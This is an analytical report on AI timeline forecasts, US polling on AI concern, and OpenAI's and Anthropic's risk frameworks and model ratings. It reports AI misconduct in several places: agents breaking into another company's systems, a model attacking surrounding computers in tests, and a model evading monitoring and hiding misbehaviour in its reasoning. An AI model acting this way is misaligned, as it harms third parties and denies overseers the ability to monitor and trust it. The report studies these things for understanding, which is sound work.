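The newest revision is the largest since the scenario appeared. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

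Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company and estimated that its models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current extra speed. Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution at a pace of about 1.7 times the historical rate, which roughly matches a simple calculation:

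1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

In the scenario, AI does not speed up progress by that much until about April 2027, so on this measure reality is five months ahead of the scenario. As recently as August, the same group had found that AI's contribution to research lagged well behind the scenario's other measures.

The evidence for the revision is weaker than its size suggests. METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, which by the same arithmetic would leave AI's contribution at about 1.2. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic also had METR remove most of the evidence METR considered most useful for judging its main conclusions, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The public version supports the 1.9 figure fairly well but the 80% figure much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the probability of a superhuman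 AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He also thinks many people now revising their dates should have done so months earlier.

Critics of the group's modelling also have a stronger case than before. In August the group wrote that its earlier method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what length of task an automated coder would need to handle, or whether any finite length would be enough. Three months later, the improved model turned out to be wrong too. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, it had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the error and say they don't yet know its cause. A model this far off within a year of its publication is weak support for any particular date,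 including the new one.

"Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", the November post, repeats the mistake made with the title of AI 2027. Its title omits the condition about a slowdown and gives no probability. If 2027 passes uneventfully, critics will quote it. The condition could also make the forecast impossible to score. The post urges AI companies to pause or slow down, and if they do, nobody will be able to tell whether the date would have been right.

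## Public concern about AI through the warnings of 2023 to 2026

Concern about AI in the United States dipped around the end of 2024 and then recovered. Depending on the question, it is now about as high as in 2023, when AI warnings became front-page news, or higher. If repeated warnings had worn people out, concern should have fallen over this period. Its persistence doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect, however, because AI itself changed so much over the same years.

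### Surveys that repeat a question

Most pollsters ask a question about AI only once, and Our World in Data notes that comparable figures over long periods are rare. The most relevant exception is a question from the polling company YouGov. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). It has since repeated the question with smaller samples, usually of 1,100 to 2,000 people. MarketingProfs, a trade site, reported the result for late 2024.

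| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 43% | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | YouGov |

The 7-point fall in the year to December 2024 is probably more than chance. Allowing for YouGov's sample weighting, the 95% interval is about 2 to 12 points. The 95% interval for the 9-point rise by spring 2026 is about 4 to 14 points.

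Differences between the surveys may explain part of the dip. The April 2023 poll had only three questions, while in 2026 the extinction question came after 29 others about AI. More people were also unsure in 2026 (18%) than in the two 2023 polls (13% and 11%).

Still, the dip in concern is the best sign of a cry-wolf effect in any of these polls. Experts and executives issued loud warnings in the spring of 2023, the following year passed without a catastrophe, and concern fell. In December 2024, within days of YouGov's lowest reading, the journalist Kevin Roose told a New York Times panel that people were "starting to discount these predictions" because new systems kept appearing and the world had not ended. But people were also getting used to chatbots, which could have calmed them regardless of the warnings. Concern also recovered within 18 months, which probably would not have happened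 if the warnings had permanently lost their credibility.

Other pollsters repeat questions on topics other than extinction. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) has the longest series. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks about jobs. Gallup (2026) runs a yearly survey with Bentley University, and Semafor reported the survey's main figures.

| Question | Readings | Pollster |
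|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) | Pew Research Center |
| AI's effect on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 47% (June 2025), 46% (April 2026) | YouGov |
| AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025), nearly 40% (2026) | Gallup |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
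| Workers concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI | 35% (July 2023), 35% (March 2024), 34% (August 2024), 35% (June 2025), 36% (April 2026) | YouGov |

None of these series ends lower than it began. In Gallup's survey, attitudes towards AI improved for two years before worsening in 2026. Pew's figure rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has barely changed since.

Workers' concern about their own jobs has hardly changed in three years, even though far more Americans now expect AI to cut jobs overall. People seem to have accepted the general warning without applying it to themselves.

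There is also a political split within the national figures. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about extinction in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. Party politics probably explains why only liberals became more worried. Simple fatigue cannot explain it, because both groups had lived through the same three years of warnings. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

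### Differently worded polls

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Most of the gap between this figure and YouGov's 45% from the spring probably comes from the wording of the questions rather than a rise in concern. The claim that AI could potentially threaten survival is much weaker than the claim that it will end the human race. In addition, only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents had no opinion, while 18% of YouGov's chose "not sure".

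Two other polls show how much the wording matters. Two weeks before Quinnipiac's result, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a figure 10 points lower. In a poll of registered voters in May and June, only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so these figures don't contradict each other, but they can't be compared directly.

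### A warning with a deadline: the 2024 elections

Most warnings about AI have no end date, but those about AI and the 2024 elections did. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, and pointed to the many elections ahead. Later that month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

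Researchers later found much less AI-made disinformation in the 2024 elections than people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral cases in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that such material had measurably affected the US presidential result, but said the data on voters' behaviour was too limited to be sure. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 political deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and the makers of the rest could have produced something similar cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers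 had rated during major elections that year.

The warning that AI fakes would disrupt elections in 2024 was a false alarm, at least as far as anyone could measure, but it was correct that people would try. Precautions may have prevented some of the harm. Meta said that its image generator had refused about 590,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But Kapoor and Narayanan's finding suggests that precautions don't deserve much of the credit, since someone who was refused a fake image could have made a misleading one by other means.

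If this false alarm had made AI warnings less credible, concern about deepfakes should have fallen first. In March 2025, four months after the American election, 58% of Americans were very concerned about the spread of misleading deepfakes, according to YouGov (2025). The figure was 63% in both June 2025 and April 2026, when it was the highest for any of the 15 possible harms that YouGov (2026) listed. These polls were taken too late to show whether concern dropped immediately after the elections, but it did not stay low.

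People may not have counted the warning about election deepfakes as false. Few voters read audits, and nobody announced that the danger had passed, much as the Weather Service doesn't tell people when no tornado follows a warning. Deepfakes also kept spreading in other forms, such as fraud and fake pornography, which gave people in 2026 reasons to worry that were unrelated to the elections.

### Why steady concern does not settle the question

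Polls measure how concerned people are about AI, not how they responded to any particular warning, and concern has many causes besides warnings. Since 2023, AI has become far more capable, its misbehaviour has caused real incidents, and news coverage has grown. All three would raise concern even if people ignored every warning.

Suppose, with invented figures, that better AI and more incidents would have raised concern from 45% to 60%, but readers tired of the warnings discounted them enough to take 13 points off. A poll would show 47%, the same result as if better AI and more incidents had added only 2 points and nobody had tired of the warnings. Pew's results, which have been flat since 2023, are ambiguous in the same way. Concern may have reached its natural level, or growing danger and growing weariness may have roughly cancelled out.

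A fairer test would compare people's responses to similar warnings at different times. Quinnipiac's polls of March and September 2026 come closest, because between the two polls OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning of human extinction. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This might be a sign of fatigue, but the question is about daily life, and someone who had just become afraid of extinction could still expect AI to be useful day to day.

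### What a headline about extinction does

Experiments avoid this problem by giving warnings to some people and not to others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI warnings. It tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

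They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants:

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

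The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the many tests. These effects are small, but people read only five headlines.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first study, the extinction headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The only result favouring the distraction argument came from the second study, where participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce this result. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were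 more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this evidence leaves open whether the warnings distract institutions, for example by changing what funders pay for and what regulators work on. The warnings could distract a minister, who has limited staff to divide among issues, even if they don't distract survey respondents, who can rate each issue separately.

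The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are much weaker evidence about a cry-wolf effect. Hoes and Gilardi showed people one set of headlines and questioned them straight away, without repeating the warnings over months or telling anyone that an earlier warning had proved false. The experiments do show that new warnings could still affect people in 2024, after a year in which extinction had often been in the news. Total fatigue is therefore unlikely, but the effect might have been, say, twice as large in early 2023. To measure fatigue, researchers could tell a random half of participants about past AI warnings that failed, give everyone the same new warning, and compare their responses.

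### Concern without action

Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters shows that concern about AI may have little effect on voters' priorities. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, which means that more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked two other issues above AI.

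Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that might move people to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

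Trippenbach and colleagues' summary describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method gives only relative scores, so it cannot show how many people would sign a petition after reading even the best message. They work in advocacy and campaigning and want a message that mobilises people. This explains why they treat a ranking of messages as a guide to strategy, though it doesn't make the test unfair.

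They think the response to extinction warnings was weak because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They don't blame false alarms. They report that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% in various polls, but AI ranked low among important problems in their own survey of five countries. If they are right, extinction warnings never produced much action, so a cry-wolf effect had little to reduce.

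Their search data fits this explanation. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Stories about individual families prompted more searches than warnings about risks to everyone, although search figures cannot show what people did next.

Americans support precautions when asked. In April 2026, 75% told YouGov that AI should be regulated more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favoured independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted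 to slow AI but not stop it.

This is closer to compliance than worry is, but people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up. Even when the question mentions slower development, it doesn't specify what they would lose. Researchers could measure this better by asking whether people would accept a specific loss, such as waiting an extra year for an AI model they use at work, or by recording how they vote when a candidate proposes one.

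### The dispute over Jacob Coxon

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger's post had more than 37 million views.

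Jones (2026) makes the accusation most directly in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns against AI companies. He argues that insiders have raised alarms for years to advertise their technology, that none has come true, and that the public no longer knows what to believe. As support, he cites Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars. These were promises by other people about other technologies, so although they are a reason to distrust executives' predictions in general, they don't show that AI warnings have failed.

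Jones offers no evidence that the public has become harder to alarm, and the polls suggest otherwise. His claim about distrust has more support, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust could eventually make companies' own warnings less persuasive without affecting those of outsiders. Jones thinks there is a real danger that AI could help people build biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and that exaggeration hides this danger.

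Serazio (2026) makes a more careful case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He points out that an open letter in March 2023 used much the same language as Coxon, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. He argues that a warning can be sincere and still help sell the product, because investors want to own the most powerful technology in history. Critics had said the same of Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April. However, the 2023 letter called for a pause and gave no date for a disaster, so its age doesn't make it a false alarm.

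Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately. But he argues that expertise in building AI doesn't make someone an expert on war or on how a whole species could die out, and that nobody has convincingly explained the last step to extinction. He also blames a decade of "Doomer" talk for making AI companies richer and more powerful. On this account, investors have listened to the warnings too eagerly, which is almost the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

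Coxon and Hubinger have a good answer to the charge that their warnings are marketing. Coxon had left the company, and Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe, which is unlikely to attract customers. But they can't answer Marcus by showing they are sincere, because people can sincerely believe something false. Waiting to see what happens won't settle the matter quickly either, since a warning of a 10% risk will probably look like a false alarm even if the figure is right.

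### Warnings that people keep to themselves

Polls can measure the public's response only to warnings that someone gave. In ten studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters for fear of blame. One study asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences to imagine warning the public about two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for, one severe but unlikely and the other likely but less severe. The researchers worried more about criticism for warning of the unlikely risk, by 3.56 to 2.96 on the study's scale.

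In another study, 539 Americans imagined warning of a storm. For some, the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for the rest, it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths was about the same, but people were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the chance was 1%.

The fear of looking alarmist is partly justified. Study participants judged a warning less justifiable if the disaster did not happen, and even judges and lawyers made this mistake. But after a false alarm, audiences found the person who gave the warning more trustworthy and less to blame if that person had stated the probability. Most Israelis remained willing to follow earthquake alerts after a false one in 2024. Someone who keeps quiet to avoid looking alarmist may therefore be withholding a useful warning when stating its probability would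 have reduced the blame for a false alarm.

People were also more willing to speak up after others had, which may be why Hubinger and others gave their own estimates within days of Coxon's post. All of these studies used imagined situations, and the one with AI researchers measured how much they worried about criticism, not whether they stayed silent. Nobody knows how many researchers have seen a danger and said nothing. Caviola and colleagues suggest systems that let experts warn anonymously. This would remove the fear of blame, but readers could not check the warner's record or motives.

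## Risk levels for frontier models at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies also issue warnings when they rate their own models. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest level on its scale, Critical, for its hacking ability. Two months later Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. OpenAI was rating what Astra can do without safeguards, while Anthropic was rating the danger that remains with safeguards in place, so the two ratings alone don't show that Anthropic's model is much safer.

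### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rates its most advanced models on three abilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each ability:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without a human |
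| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

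A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring for misuse. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do harm before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, using test scores as part of the evidence, and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

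Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still using the 2025 definition when it rated Astra. In August, OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also described new security and monitoring rules. The company had paused some training for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into another company's systems, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In late September, OpenAI was still writing a framework to formalise such practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

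OpenAI obeyed its own instruction only if a set of blog posts counts as specifying a standard. Even if it does, the company wrote the standard while developing the model that required it.

### Anthropic's thresholds and leftover risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has no steps like High and Critical. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons (which Anthropic calls CB-1)
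- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones (CB-2)
- having enough access and autonomy inside important organisations that sabotage by the model could make a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating research, or dramatically speeding it up

None of the four concerns hacking, although hacking ability was Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. At CB-1, for example, its plans include classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and precautions against model theft. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

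Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose directors, must also approve.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report estimating the risk that remains after its safeguards. For misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this estimate on several linked claims: the models probably lack strong covert abilities, their known faults do little harm, severe hidden faults are very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the damage. The "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 is based on this kind of reasoning. A model with great hacking ability can still be rated low if it is unlikely to misuse that ability and safeguards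 would probably limit the harm.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's "low" is its judgement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The two companies may therefore agree more than their labels suggest, but the judgements aren't interchangeable, because OpenAI's is mainly about cyberattacks and Anthropic's is mainly about misalignment.

### The ratings so far

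| Date | Model | Rating | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | ASL-3 safeguards | Precautionary: could not rule out help with weapons |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High, biology and chemistry | Precautionary |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | High, cybersecurity | Precautionary |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Possibly Critical, cybersecurity | Early tests; could not rule it out |
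| September 1, 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Critical, cybersecurity | Working attacks on well-defended software |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | CB-1 met, CB-2 not met; misalignment risk low | Tests, and recent incidents |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Misalignment risk low; research threshold not met | Tests and judgement |
| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic's research as a whole | Research threshold met | Expected future models |

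Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Opus 4 in May 2025, according to MarketNews. It called the step provisional because it had not established that the model needed them. OpenAI took the same approach to its first High ratings. AI Productivity reports that OpenAI extended the cyber safeguards from GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, to its general-purpose GPT-5.4.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code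 in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, though one browser and one operating system don't obviously count as the "many" critical systems in OpenAI's definition. A model can also reach Critical by carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets with little direction, and the best evidence of this comes from outside the company. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the Institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had no planted way in, so the models had to find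 their own. The Institute thinks the result supports the Critical rating of both models. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to test a capability rating but doesn't show what a customer could do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

### How the scales have changed

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they had played no practical part in its work. That was sensible, since people learn little from levels that require no distinct action, as the US colour-coded terrorism alerts had shown.

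The same revision removed persuasion from the abilities that OpenAI rates. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and said it would handle the problem through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz was not convinced. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he quotes an assessment generated by OpenAI's own o3 model, which called the argument "strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. Under the old framework, a model would have been Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such an ability seems capable of causing severe harm. OpenAI may have been right that current models were nowhere near it, but that would justify giving them a low rating rather than removing the category.

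*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the revision, criticised the cyber thresholds, arguing that High was vague and Critical seemed extremely demanding. A model reached Critical less than a year and a half after the post.

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI used the clause, the definition of a High rating would stay the same but the rating would require less than before, so readers would need both the rating and the announcement to understand how OpenAI was managing the risk.

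Anthropic has revised its policy more often:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Separated abilities from safeguards; a model's ability to copy itself and survive no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added one for helping state weapons programmes |
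| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves ASL-3 must stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite; separated Anthropic's own plans from industry-wide recommendations |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified that the research threshold means doubling AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports |
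| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Clarified that the research threshold requires AI progress to speed up, not merely to depend on AI |

Some of these changes came at convenient times. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before Anthropic first applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people getting around the model's safeguards, not an employee stealing the model. That may be correct, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

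In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, which concerned entry-level research work. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no threshold for entry-level research. The practical loss was small, because Anthropic had already promised to publish the sabotage assessments that crossing the threshold would have required. But people following the ratings would no longer learn whether Anthropic thought a model had crossed it.

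The rewrite also ended what many people had understood as a promise to stop if Anthropic could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promise when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence by the staff member who led the rewrite, concedes that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

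GovAI's argument is reasonable for a company choosing what to promise next, but it does less to make the new version credible, because readers have seen Anthropic withdraw a commitment when keeping it began to look burdensome.

### Four reasons a level changes

A published risk level can change because the company has a more capable model, better evidence about the same model, better safeguards, or a new definition of the level. Only a more capable model means that AI has become more powerful, but announcements of all four changes can look alike.

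Astra is rated Critical, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's High, because it is a more capable model. The AI Security Institute gave both models the same task, and only Astra completed it.

By contrast, OpenAI changed its statement about Astra between August 7 and September 1 mainly because it had run more tests. *OpenAI Pauses Astra at 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (Park, 2026), published on a site whose reporters appear to be AI systems, stated on August 8 that Astra had already "crossed into" Critical. OpenAI had written only that it couldn't rule this out. The article's claim turned out to be true, but if the later tests had cleared Astra, its readers would have thought that OpenAI was withdrawing a finding it had never made.

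Anthropic's misalignment rating also changed because of evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving earlier models, which it had already discussed in its August risk report, so the higher rating does not imply that the new model was more dangerous. The earlier models had presumably been just as risky when Anthropic rated the risk "very low".

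Stronger safeguards can change what a company releases without changing what the model can do. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one model with two sets of protections, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Marcus mistook new safeguards for a lower estimate of the danger when he treated the June release of Fable 5 as proof of a trick.

Astra's abilities and safeguards changed at the same launch. OpenAI reported that when testers tried to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding computers instead of doing their task, Sol tried to attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A user may therefore face less risk from Astra than from Sol, even though Astra's risk level is higher. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also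 reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and that the model could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to.

A company can remove a risk rating by revising its framework, without changing the model. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion. In April 2025 it dropped both the Medium level and the persuasion category from its framework, so a reader comparing o1's ratings with those of a later model could easily think the danger had gone away.

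Anthropic's research threshold combines several of these causes. A company meets the threshold if it sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. In Anthropic's example, if the resources and efficiency behind its models normally grow 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' growth into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two Anthropic statements from November that seemed to contradict each other. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the 9th, said that the model had probably not met the threshold. The company's stock market prospectus, dated the 10th, said that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card's statement is about a model and the prospectus's is about a trend.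 Mowshowitz (2026) was less forgiving in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, where he discussed this part of the card under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

Between the two documents, Anthropic changed how it applied the word "expect". No new model appeared in that time, and the definition had stayed the same since version 3.4 took effect in July. Days earlier, METR had published an estimate of 1.9 times the former rate, so a small further acceleration would be enough to meet the threshold. The other way to meet it is for a model to fully automate AI research, which METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to do.

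METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold then. If so, Anthropic's announcement came almost four months late. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company did finish one of the safeguards it had planned for this threshold, an automated system for finding weaknesses in its protections. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

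### Why no published rating has come down

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have lowered a model's published risk rating. OpenAI came closest when it removed o1's persuasion rating, but that was a change to the scale.

Rising capability explains much of the increase in risk levels. Companies replace their models every few months, usually with stronger ones, so the newest model rarely deserves a lower capability rating than the last. Companies' testing methods also favour upward revisions. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a way to get more out of the model. On that view, later tests can show that a rating was too low but not that it was too high.

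This does not explain why neither company has lowered a precautionary rating. A company assigns one when it is unsure, so some should turn out to be too high. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the table's three precautionary ratings from 2025 and early 2026 independently had a 50% chance of being correct. The chance that all three were correct would be only 12.5% (0.5³). At least one was probably too high, but neither company seems to have checked which.

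The companies had little reason to reassess an old model's risk level. By the time better tests existed, the model's safeguards were already in place and its successor needed testing. Lowering a rating also carries a risk that American officials faced with the colour-coded terrorism alerts, since people would blame the company if someone then misused the model. Leaving an obsolete model's rating unchanged does little harm, but it leaves no record of how often models turn out to have the dangerous capabilities that companies said they could not rule out.

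In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help a novice make a known weapon. That shows the company was right to prepare, but it doesn't show that Opus 4 could have given the same help 16 months and several models earlier.

### Are precautionary ratings justified?

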